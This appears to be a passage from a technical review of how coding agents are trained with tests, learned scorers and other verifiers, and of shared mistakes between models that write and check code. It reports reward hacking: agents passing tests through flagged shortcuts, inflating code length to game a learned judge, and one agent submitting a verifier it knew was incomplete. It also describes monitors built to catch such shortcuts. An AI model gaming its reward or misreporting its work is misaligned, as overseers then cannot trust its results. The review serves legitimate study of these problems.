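A coding agent can be trained on these verdicts, at least in short experiments and with an accurate enough verifier. Zeng and colleagues trained one agent using Dockerless's scores as the reward and another using the results of the repositories' own tests. The first resolved 62.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, and the second resolved 62.4%. Both started at 60.6%, so neither reward made much difference on that benchmark. Training with a less accurate scorer produced no gain.

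### Training tasks with generated tests

Most commits (saved changes to the code) in a project's history have no formal issue, and many have no test. To build R2E-Gym, Jain and colleagues turned small commits, with at most five source files and 100 edited lines, into training tasks. If a commit had a fail-to-pass test, they used it. Otherwise, a language model wrote one with the merged change in its prompt. A model then wrote an issue from the commit, the tests and their output, with instructions to describe the bug without revealing the fix. This produced 8,135 tasks, more than three times as many as SWE-Gym.

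A model that has read the merged change can easily write a test that requires some detail of that change. Writing the issue from the tests probably helps, because the issue is then more likely to mention what the tests require.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted the tasks from repositories outside SWE-bench, and Jain and colleagues trained Qwen models to imitate the 3,321 attempts that passed. They also trained one agent on 400 attempts at synthetic tasks and another on 400 attempts at real ones. The agent trained on synthetic tasks resolved 27.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, and the one trained on real tasks resolved 28.0%, a difference of one issue.

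The result suggests that synthetic tasks are good enough for this kind of training. It doesn't isolate the effect of the generated tests' quality, because the issue text changed too, and R2E-Gym mixes generated tests with developers' own. The tests were also used only to filter a stronger model's attempts. This use is undemanding, because an attempt that ends in a slightly wrong patch still shows how to search a repository, run code and make an edit. Xu and colleagues cite the DeepSWE team's experience as evidence that synthetic issues are much less effective than real ones.

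### Filtering examples without tests

Dockerless can do the same filtering without running tests. Zeng and colleagues collected 16,000 attempts in a bare Linux system, with none of the projects' dependencies installed, and trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on different selections from them. For comparison, they trained the same model on attempts made in working environments. The table shows the share of issues resolved on three benchmarks.

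| Training examples | SWE-bench Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 59.6% | 41.3% | 32.3% |
| All 16,000 | 58.8% | 41.3% | 31.9% |
| 4,000 at random | 58.2% | 44.3% | 32.0% |
| 4,000 with the highest Dockerless scores | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| 4,000 from working environments | 60.0% | 48.3% | 33.9% |

Training on unfiltered attempts did not help or slightly hurt, while training on Dockerless's selection worked about as well as training on attempts from working environments. Dockerless's selection beat a random one by 2.4 to 3.4 points. Some of this advantage may come from which issues were selected, since Dockerless ranked all 16,000 attempts together and may have given the highest scores mostly to attempts at easy issues.

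Filtering tolerates many errors. *The Verification Horizon* points out that a filter mainly has to keep bad examples out, and can discard good ones when there are plenty of candidates. The Qwen Team tested this on a different task, writing whole projects from a description. A model trained on 9,139 examples chosen by a judge scored 23.5, while one trained on the same number chosen at random scored 21.6. A model trained on all 19,050 examples scored 24.8, so more data made up for the lack of a judge, but training took more compute.

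### What one wrong verdict teaches

In reinforcement learning the agent learns from its own attempts, so the verdicts have much more influence. Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close relative. The agent makes several attempts at the same issue, the verifier gives each one a reward, and the method converts the rewards into advantages:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

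Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes an attempt's steps more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose four attempts receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the accepted attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. Training therefore pushes the agent towards the accepted patch and away from the other three. It does so just as strongly when the accepted patch is wrong, even if one of the rejected patches is correct.

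The same mistake matters less on an easy issue. With rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, each accepted attempt has an advantage of only 0.58, so a wrong patch among them is reinforced a third as strongly. A false rejection is worse there, because if a correct patch is the only one rejected, its advantage is −1.73.

If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the issue. Generated verifiers often fail by rejecting every correct patch for an issue. If they reject the wrong patches too, the rewards are equal, so the failure wastes computing time but doesn't teach the agent anything false.

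Graded scores rarely tie, so even tiny differences between attempts affect training. If a learned scorer gives the four attempts 0.30, 0.28, 0.28 and 0.28, the advantages are again 1.73 and −0.58. Because the calculation divides by the standard deviation, a difference of 0.02, which may be pure noise, affects training as strongly as a large one. Zeng and colleagues scored each patch twice and averaged the results to make the reward more stable.

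### Which errors do damage

Developers' own tests make both kinds of error too, and experiments have measured how much harm each does. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym with two families of language models. They counted a suspected error only if they could reproduce it by running code, for example by writing a reasonable alternative fix that the tests rejected. They then used GRPO to train a 9-billion-parameter model on sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set.

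In the original set, 74% of the tasks that the untrained model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes. Those tasks did little harm, because the agent's attempts at them almost always all failed, leaving it nothing to learn from. Only 20% of the tasks that the model sometimes solved had such a test, but those tasks supplied about a fifth of all the groups of attempts that the agent learned from. Their tests accept some correct patches and reject others, which trains the agent to favor details that the issue doesn't require.

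Agents trained on a set of audited tasks of the same size and similar difficulty scored 2.4 points higher on held-out issues from SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. Dropping only the never-solved tasks, a common shortcut, gave no such gain.

False acceptances seemed to matter less. About 26% of the distinct patches that passed the audited tasks' tests were wrong. Zhang and colleagues added tests that caught a quarter of these, but the agent's score on held-out issues didn't change detectably. The agent trained with the new tests also failed them about as often as the agent trained without them, so it hadn't learned to avoid the errors. However, the new tests missed three quarters of the known false acceptances, and removing more of them might have had a detectable effect.

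Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, reports a similar result for short Python exercises. The experiment compared rewards based on about three tests per exercise with rewards based on about a hundred. The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, and roughly half of the programs they wrongly rewarded had real bugs. Yet on held-out exercises, the agent trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the main runs lasted 400 steps, so the result may not carry over to agents that work in whole repositories.

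One possible explanation is that each weak test accepts different mistakes, so the agent has no general trick to learn. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) supports this. Its experiments kept the share of false acceptances fixed and varied the number of prompts that accepted the same wrong answer. The model exploited a wrong answer more when more prompts accepted it.

At the same rate of false acceptance, a learned scorer is probably a more dangerous reward than incomplete tests. An agent can exploit a gap in one project's tests only in that project, whereas a scorer judges every issue with the same weights. If confident summaries raise its scores, an agent can gain reward by writing them for every issue. This conclusion is tentative because *Wrong the Same Way* used wrong answers chosen by the experimenters instead of a scorer's natural mistakes.

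### Two scorers, one collapse

Shum and colleagues used the two small scorers as rewards for training an agent. The scorers had nearly equal selection gains (4.7 points for scorer A and 4.5 for scorer B), but the agent improved smoothly when trained with scorer A, while training with scorer B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

A had the higher AUC and was about three times better calibrated. Both were trained on 20,000 trajectories. A's trajectories came from several agents and several collections of issues, with two correct for every wrong one. B's came from Claude alone and from one collection, with four wrong for every correct one.

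Selection uses only the top score for each issue, while reinforcement learning uses all of them. B could often rank a correct patch first and still misjudge the rest. On a sample of eight issues with 32 attempts each, it often gave low scores to correct patches and high scores to wrong ones. Training on such scores pushes the agent away from correct patches and toward wrong ones.

Shum and colleagues also blame B's poor calibration, arguing that a calibrated score moves the agent, on average, in the same direction as the true result would. But calibration alone isn't enough. If half of all patches are correct, a scorer that gives every patch 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, yet the agent can't learn anything from it. Some calibration errors are also harmless. If a scorer overrates all the patches for an issue by the same amount, subtracting the group's average cancels the error. B's poor ranking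 within issues is the more likely cause of the collapse, but A and B differed in both ranking and calibration, so the experiment can't show which was responsible.

For the main experiment, Shum and colleagues combined the finished SWE-RM with tests. If s is SWE-RM's score, between 0 and 1, a patch that passes the tests earns 1 + s, a patch that fails earns s, and an unfinished attempt earns s − 0.5. A failing patch can therefore never earn more than a passing one. The score still separates attempts with the same test result, so the agent can learn from an issue even when every attempt fails, although it then learns only from the scorer.

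The agent trained on the combined reward resolved 54.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for the one trained on tests alone. The agent trained on SWE-RM alone improved quickly at first but less later in training. The table shows the same agents' scores on four other benchmarks. The last row is for a scorer trained on only 5,000 trajectories, which was about as good at selection but had a lower AUC and worse calibration.

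| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated scorer | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

For a repository without tests, the second row matters most. SWE-RM alone did about as well as tests alone on all four benchmarks, while the weaker scorer reduced the agent's successes by a third to a half.

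*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a similar bonus without a separate scorer. The agent compares pairs of its own attempts that had the same test result, and the attempts it prefers get a slightly higher reward. The bonus is too small to rank a failing attempt above a passing one. It consistently improved results for two Qwen models, but it also depends on having tests.

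### Rewards without any tests

Dockerless and R4P can supply the whole reward. Zeng and colleagues started from the model they had trained on Dockerless's selection, and gave it 50 steps of GRPO with eight attempts per issue. They compared three rewards:

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (starting model) | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| DeepSWE scorer | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |
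| Dockerless | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Real tests | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

On the first two benchmarks, Dockerless produced well over half the gain that real tests did. On SWE-bench Pro, no reward helped much. With gains this small, a difference of half a point between rewards could easily be due to chance. It is clearer that the DeepSWE scorer, whose AUC on SWE-bench Verified was 14 points lower than Dockerless's, gave no improvement on any of the benchmarks.

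The agent that learned from real tests also worked in fully built environments, while the other two worked in the bare Linux system, so its small lead could come from either the tests or the environments. Working without a built environment does seem to lower performance in compiled languages. In the earlier imitation-training stage, the model trained on attempts from working environments scored 7 points higher on Rust and 13 points higher on C. Zeng and colleagues suggest that it had learned from compiler errors, which were absent from the other model's training data.

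When run without an environment, as it would have to be on projects that nobody can build, the final Dockerless agent resolved 53.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 50.2% for the original Qwen model. Dockerless is limited more by its need for a reference patch than by its slow search, since scoring took only about 7% of the time spent on each attempt during training.

R4P needs no reference patch, so it could also reward attempts at open issues. Xu and colleagues used its verdicts as the only reward for training Mini-SE, an agent that can search and edit code but not run it. After 300 training steps on R2E-Gym's issues, Mini-SE's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose 10 percentage points to 26.2%. Its success rate under real tests rose along with its reward, so it was not just learning to produce patches that R4P accepts.

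Xu and colleagues did not train a second Mini-SE on real tests, so the effect of R4P's errors on training is unknown. They did see signs of conflicting feedback, since the updates to the model were about 25% larger than those reported for earlier agents. They consider this noise acceptable because R4P makes far more issues usable for training. The 10-point gain also started from a low base, and some of it may reflect the agent learning to use its two tools. It is weak evidence that R4P could improve an agent that already resolves 60% of issues.

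### When the agent exploits its reward

Training changes the patches that a verifier has to judge. If an approach earns a reward without solving the issue, the agent will use it more often, and a rare verifier error can become common. Researchers call this reward hacking. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, June 2026) measures it in agents trained with ordinary test suites and describes two defences.

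One defence is a quality judge, an agent that inspects each task before training. It explores the repository, runs commands and reads the tests, then decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. The Qwen Team compared its decisions with human labels and found that, when the judge could also read the reference patch, 76% of the tasks it approved for matching tests had them, and it found 87% of all such tasks. Training only on approved tasks gave better results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified.

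The judge can't stop an agent from taking shortcuts on a sound task, so the Qwen Team added a monitor during training. It records the agent's commands, network use and edits, and lowers the reward when they match a known kind of shortcut. The table shows the average results on three versions of SWE-bench. The first row is the sum of the other two.

| Attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
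|---|---:|---:|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed, with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed, with no flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |

The unmonitored agent scored almost 8 points higher on the tests alone, but 20 points lower when flagged passes were counted as failures. Its rate of unflagged passes fell sharply late in training, although its overall pass rate stayed high. A developer who watched only the reward would have missed the problem or mistaken it for progress.

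The size of the improvement is less certain, because the same monitor shaped the training and measured the result. If the agent learned a shortcut that the monitor didn't detect, passes that used it would count as genuine fixes. The unmonitored agent may also have taken shortcuts on some issues it could have solved properly, in which case 40.2% understates its ability.

Agents can exploit learned judges too. In another Qwen Team experiment, an agent built web pages and a model judged them from the source code and screenshots. The agent learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. A judge that operated the pages in a browser did not have this weakness, and training with it produced better pages. Dockerless, R4P and SWE-RM all judge by reading, so they could have similar weaknesses, which a short training run might not reveal.

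### Do verifiers have to be renewed?

The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as an agent improves, so verifiers must develop alongside the agents they judge. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent updated the team's monitor by examining recent attempts, especially those that had passed or been flagged, and adding any recurring new shortcut to the list.

This experiment compared a renewed monitor with no monitor at all. It shows the value of having a monitor, but one frozen at the start might have done as well. A run with a frozen monitor, reviewed afterwards by people or by a different monitor, would show whether renewal helps.

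Several fixed verifiers held up for as long as researchers tested them. R4P's verdicts were still useful after 300 training steps. In Zhang's experiment with short exercises, exploitation of the weak tests had not grown even after 800 steps, twice the original number. The evidence therefore doesn't show that every fixed reward eventually fails.

However, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows mathematically that training on a fixed, imperfect verifier can raise the reward while making the answers less correct, and it gives the conditions under which this happens. The Qwen Team's unmonitored agent declined late in training, which fits that pattern, so a good result after 50 steps is weak evidence about a much longer run. Xu and colleagues list R4P's fixed weights as a limitation for this reason.

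Developers could renew the tests by training the model that writes them. *ExecCritic* (2026) rewards a test-writing agent for tests that fail on the old code, pass on the reference patch and separate correct candidates from wrong ones. The agent gets no credit for rejecting a candidate if the test crashes, so it can't increase its reward by writing tests that crash. *Code-A1* (2026) trains a code-writing model and a test-writing model against each other. The test writer gets a higher reward for valid tests that the current code writer fails, so the tests get harder as the code improves. The code writer also has to keep passing tests it once failed.

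All this requires a trusted source of correct verdicts, or the new verifier may be no better than the old one. ExecCritic relies on reference patches and on candidates already known to be right or wrong. Xu and colleagues propose periodically checking R4P against issues that have good tests, and retraining it where its verdicts and the tests disagree. A company could do this with its well-tested projects while training an agent on the untested ones, but it would have to assume that the agent exploits R4P in the same ways in both.

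## Does a model overlook mistakes like its own when it checks code?

A model probably does overlook mistakes like its own when it checks code, but the evidence from code is mostly indirect. Models that see faulty code tend to write tests that accept the fault, whoever wrote the code. When different models write programs from the same description, those programs also tend to fail on the same inputs. It is less clear whether a model judges its own patches less accurately than another model's, because most experiments that compare how models judge their own and others' work use mathematics or general-knowledge questions.

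A checker could miss such mistakes in three ways. The first is that the patch writer and the test writer may misread the issue in the same way. In the Java library whose `equals` methods wrongly treated two NaNs as equal, both might assume that the report concerns only one class. The patch would then fix only that class, and the test wouldn't check the others. This can happen even if neither model sees the other's work.

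A test writer that sees the patch may copy the patch's mistakes into its tests. If the patch makes `equals` throw an exception for NaN, the test writer may assume this is intended and write a test that requires the exception.

Finally, a judge that reads and scores patches may give too much credit to those that resemble its own output, even when it has interpreted the issue correctly.

### What shared mistakes cost

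As an illustration, suppose an agent writes 100 patches, of which 60 are correct, and generated tests accept 54 of the correct ones. If the tests also accept 20% of the 40 wrong patches, 8 of the 62 accepted patches (13%) are wrong. If mistakes shared by the patches and the tests raise that 20% to 60%, 24 of the 78 accepted patches (31%) are wrong. A developer without trusted labels would see the pass rate rise from 62% to 78% and might think the agent had improved.

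Shared mistakes also make a second check less useful. Suppose the developer adds another set of tests that, like the first, accepts 90% of correct patches and 20% of wrong ones. The developer now accepts only patches that pass both sets. If the two sets' mistakes are independent, about 49 correct patches and 1.6 wrong ones pass both, so about 3% of accepted patches are wrong. If the mistakes are identical, the share stays at 13%.

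### Tests written with faulty code in view

The clearest evidence from code concerns tests that copy a mistake. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected five language models' wrong solutions to short Python exercises. They dropped the solutions whose faults were easiest to expose, then had the models write tests. A test counted as detecting a fault if it failed on the wrong solution and passed on the reference solution.

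Tests that a model wrote in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests it wrote in a new conversation from the task description alone. Coding agents often fix code and then test it in the same session.

Showing the code in a new conversation had a similar effect. Adding the code to the description lowered detection by 13.2 percentage points on average, and then removing the description lowered it by only another 1.9 points. The models seem to rely mostly on the code when it is included. Prompting them to reason step by step, or to verify their tests afterwards, did not solve the problem.

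The main problem with tests written after seeing faulty code is probably that they expect the wrong results. Tests written from the description alone detected more faults, even though in many cases they triggered the faulty behaviour less often. Konstantinou and colleagues did not compare a model's own code with other models' code, so their result concerns exposure to faulty code in general.

The same thing happens with faults that people wrote. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, used 318 Java methods from open-source projects, each with a real bug and a known fix. One method, which compares text, wrongly treated the string "abc" as different from a `StringBuilder` holding the same three letters. A model that saw this code wrote a test requiring the two to be unequal.

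The table shows average results for 11 models, two of which ran both with and without extended reasoning. The percentages are shares of all generated tests, and they are low because most tests check inputs that the buggy and fixed versions handle the same way.

| What the model saw when writing tests | Tests that require the bug | Tests that catch the bug |
|---|---:|---:|
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
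| Buggy code, with instructions to look for bugs first | 3.85% | 3.06% |
| Buggy code and a model's description of it | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| Neither the method's code nor a description | 1.62% | 2.52% |
| Description only | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| Description only, written after looking for bugs | 1.91% | 4.98% |
| Fixed code | 0.46% | 8.51% |

Hiding the buggy code helped only when a description of the intended behaviour replaced it. A model wrote this description after reading the buggy code, and could often work out from it what the method should do. Two people inspected the descriptions behind the second-to-last row and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had described the correct behaviour for 62% of the methods and repeated the bug for 15%. Yet the models wrote much worse tests when they looked for bugs with the code still in view.

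The models that wrote the most tests that catch the bug when given fixed code also tended to write the most tests that require the bug when given buggy code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model that follows code more closely is also easier to mislead.

These findings apply quite directly to patch verification. A reproduction test must fail on the old code, which rules out any test that passes only when the reported bug is present. But a test that passes only when the candidate patch makes a new mistake also fails on the old code, so this check doesn't remove it. Echo and one of e-Otter++'s ten prompts run this risk because they show the test writer a generated patch. A verifier can avoid it by writing its tests before seeing any candidate, since the issue already describes the intended behaviour.

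*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) found evidence that a model's own incorrect code reduces the accuracy of its tests less than incorrect code by others does. The faults in the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result is a reason not to assume that both kinds of code have the same effect. On real Python bugs, including some from SWE-bench, the tests caught 13.5% of bugs when the prompt contained correct code and 7.1% when it contained incorrect code.

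### When a model tests its own work

A model's solutions pass its own tests too easily. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 50 tests for each of many programming-contest problems. On problems from AtCoder, the models' solutions did much better on these tests than on the official ones. This gap would appear if a model misread a problem the same way in its solution and its tests, but also if the tests were too easy for any program. Separating the two explanations would require running each model's tests on the other models' solutions as well.

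However, another of the paper's results suggests that tests built mainly from model output are better at catching a model's typical errors than a person's. Those tests missed many more of the human mistakes than of the models' mistakes. Language models' wrong solutions resembled one another, while people's mistakes varied widely. But benchmarks such as LiveCodeBench, which the paper examines, take the expected answers from correct solutions, so a model that helps write the inputs can't put its misreading of the problem into the answers. It can still overlook an important case.

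Ma and colleagues also explain mathematically why adding similar tests brings diminishing returns. If n tests have an average correlation of ρ in which wrong programs they catch, they are worth about

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent tests. If each test has a chance p of exposing a wrong program, the whole set exposes it with a probability of roughly 1 − (1 − p)^n_eff. Suppose p is 30% and ρ is 0.2. Twenty tests are then worth about four independent ones and catch 77% of wrong programs. However many tests the model adds, they are never worth more than five, so the detection rate can't exceed 83%.

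In the most direct experiment for patches, several models would fix the same issues and write tests for them. The experiment would then compare how well each model's tests work on its own patches and on other models' patches of similar difficulty. SWEPatchTest could supply much of the data if some of its test writers also wrote patches.

Yin and colleagues examined a related problem, in which an agent tests a verifier it has just written. Agents in VerifierBench could try a verifier on their own solutions before submitting it. The researchers read the code and work records behind 16 of GPT-6 Astra's verifiers, from 12 tasks. Each of these verifiers had rejected valid solutions because it enforced a requirement that was not in the task.

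In eight cases, the agent's trial solutions all happened to meet the unjustified requirement. One of these cases was the Django verifier that rejected any patch to a file named `__init__.py`. The agent kept repairing technical problems until the verifier accepted its correct trial patch and rejected the wrong ones, but none of its trial patches changed a file with that name. Testing more wrong patches would not have exposed the problem, because a verifier that rejects a wrong patch for a bad reason still appears to work.

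In the other eight cases, the agent never confirmed that the verifier accepted any correct solution. For one task in a simulated bank, the verifier allowed only listed operations, and the list omitted a permitted query. The solution the agent intended to be correct did not include this query, and its trial failed because the agent had used up its 20 test runs. The agent acknowledged that the check was incomplete but submitted the verifier, which rejected all nine valid solutions.

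The researchers chose these 16 cases to explain how verifiers fail, so the even split does not show how common each failure is. Only three of the verifiers judged code. All 16 cases concern false rejection, whereas the worked example above concerns false acceptance, but a shared assumption could easily cause both kinds of error. If GPT-6 Astra had also written the candidate patches for the Django issue, they might all have avoided `__init__.py`, and the verifier would have seemed reliable until it judged a correct patch from another model.

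### Programs that fail together

Engineers studied shared mistakes long before language models existed, because some safety-critical systems run several versions of a program and take a majority vote. Voting works best if the versions fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-launch decision program without communicating. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent.

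*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with agents from several companies. Of the 69 planned programs, 48 passed a screening test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 inputs in a million, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

Most of the faulty programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, when the task required the smallest circle that contains them, which can be smaller. This mistake appeared across several agents and all three programming languages. A model that makes it when writing the program could make it again when working out the expected result for a test.

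Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much the choice of model matters by having 12 models solve 224 contest problems. If two programs fail independently, one on F₁ of T tests and the other on F₂ of the same tests, they should share F₁F₂/T failures on average. For example, two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests should share 1.2 failures.

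On ordinary inputs, about 66% of the pairs of programs shared significantly more failures than expected. The overlap was larger when the same model wrote both programs, especially on unusual inputs such as the largest allowed values. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

The overlap reduced the benefit of voting. A majority vote of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain.

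Different models also make correlated errors outside code. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so switching to another leading model may help less than switching to a different kind of check.

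The results on programs are relevant to patches because a model writes both a patch and a generated test from a description. But testing a program differs from writing a second one. A model that computes the wrong circle in a program might still test a simple case whose answer is obvious. An existing codebase also contains examples and documentation that can correct a misreading. The multiple-choice results are relevant only by analogy.

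### Judges that prefer their own answers

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models from several families judge one another's answers to questions in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. They measured verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. In the worked example, 60% of all patches are correct. Accepted patches are correct 87% of the time without shared mistakes, a gain of 27 points, and 69% of the time with them, a gain of 9 points.

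Gains were largest when the verifier came from a different family, and smallest when a model judged its own answers. Models that were better at solving the problems tended to accept more wrong answers from themselves and their family, but slightly fewer from other families. A verifier accepted more of another model's mistakes when the two models' answers were more similar.

One explanation is that models prefer familiar reasoning. Another is that strong models already check their work while answering, so the mistakes that remain are hard for them to find. The Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers. The same could be true of coding agents, which often test a patch before submitting it.

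How hard the mistakes are to find matters too. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at finding errors in its own answers than in other models' answers. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's answers, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to find.

Self-preference is hard to measure for a similar reason. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) explains that a judge may favour answers from its own family because they are better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addresses this by comparing how a judge and a panel of outside judges rank the same medical answer. Every judge ranked its own answers more favourably than the panel did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges must have responded mainly to the text.

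This evidence applies to patches only by analogy, and it applies best to judges that read the code, such as learned scorers and models that grade patches against rubrics. Once a test exists, its result depends on how the patch behaves, not on how familiar it looks. A biased judge may do little harm when it chooses among one agent's attempts at an issue, because those attempts probably share a style. The bias matters more when the candidates come from different models, or when a developer accepts every patch above a fixed score.

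### Which remedies work?

Hiding the patch from the test writer prevents it from copying the patch's mistakes, but the model that wrote the patch and the model that writes the tests can still misread the issue in the same way. A checker from another model family may read it differently. The results on voting and on general questions support using one, although agents from different companies made the same geometric mistake in the missile experiment. If an issue is ambiguous, every model may choose the same wrong interpretation.

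Song tested whether a second model helps review 30 files written by Claude Opus 4.6, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Pairing Claude with GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than using GPT-5.4 twice, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. On code alone, a single review by Claude scored higher than one by another model. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no better than Claude. Because the errors were planted, the experiment does not test whether Claude overlooks mistakes it made itself. Song also discarded one set of Claude's reviews because it was unclear where they came from.

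Developers can also train a learned scorer on a mix of trajectories from several agents. This improved SWE-RM's AUC but did not always improve its choice of patch. Mixing trajectories also does not correct mistakes in the test-based labels.

Human mistakes may add more variety. Ma and colleagues gave a test-writing model people's correct and incorrect contest submissions to analyse. The resulting tests caught 90.6% of wrong submissions, compared with 81.1% for randomly generated inputs. They caught every known wrong submission for 32.6% of problems, compared with 16.7% for the random inputs. Contest sites have many failed submissions per problem, while a repository may have no rejected fix for a given issue. Developers could still collect some failed fixes from abandoned pull requests and reverted commits.

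Running the code prevents self-preference from affecting the verdict and catches mistakes that a reader may overlook, but it can't correct a wrong expected result in a test. The misleading tests in the experiments above ran normally, and faulty code passed them.

Mutation testing has the same limitation. A developer makes small changes to the code, called mutations, and counts how many the tests detect. A test that expects the size of the wrong circle may detect almost any change to the faulty program and earn a high mutation score, while missing the original mistake. Coverage can mislead in a similar way. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) finds that coverage measured on buggy code does not necessarily indicate whether the tests will catch the bug.

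Mutation testing is more informative when the starting code is known to be correct, as with a merged fix. The mutations also need to be realistic, since *SWE-Mutation* showed that conventional ones are much easier to catch.

To address unjustified requirements, Yin and colleagues recommend that the agent trace each requirement in its verifier to the task, then change a part of the solution that the task leaves open and confirm that the verifier still accepts it. For the Django issue, the agent could try a correct patch that edits `__init__.py`. It should also break one real requirement at a time and confirm that the verifier rejects the result. The agent has to reserve enough test runs for these checks, and it shouldn't count a trial that failed to run as a pass.

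Yin and colleagues did not test this remedy. Its main weakness is that the model may overlook the same variation again. Patches from other agents could supply that variation. While an issue is open, nobody knows which of these patches are correct, but a verifier that rejects them all because of the files they change is worth checking.

### Same-family verifiers still improve selection

A verifier can make many of the same mistakes as an agent and still be useful, because filtering raises the proportion of correct patches whenever correct patches pass more often than wrong ones. In the worked example, 90% of correct patches pass, so the tests still help when 60% of wrong patches also pass. They would stop helping only if the pass rate for wrong patches reached 90%.

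Two results described earlier support this. SWE-RM, which is built on a Qwen model, improved the choice among Qwen agents' patches, and Mohsin and colleagues' agent gained from choosing among its own attempts. Neither experiment included an equally capable verifier from another family, so they don't show how much the shared origin reduced the gains.

Same-family verifiers probably help because many mistakes are slips that occur in one attempt but not another. Voting had a similar benefit in the missile experiment, where average failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. Voting removed most of the isolated mistakes, but it could not help on inputs where at least two of the three programs failed.
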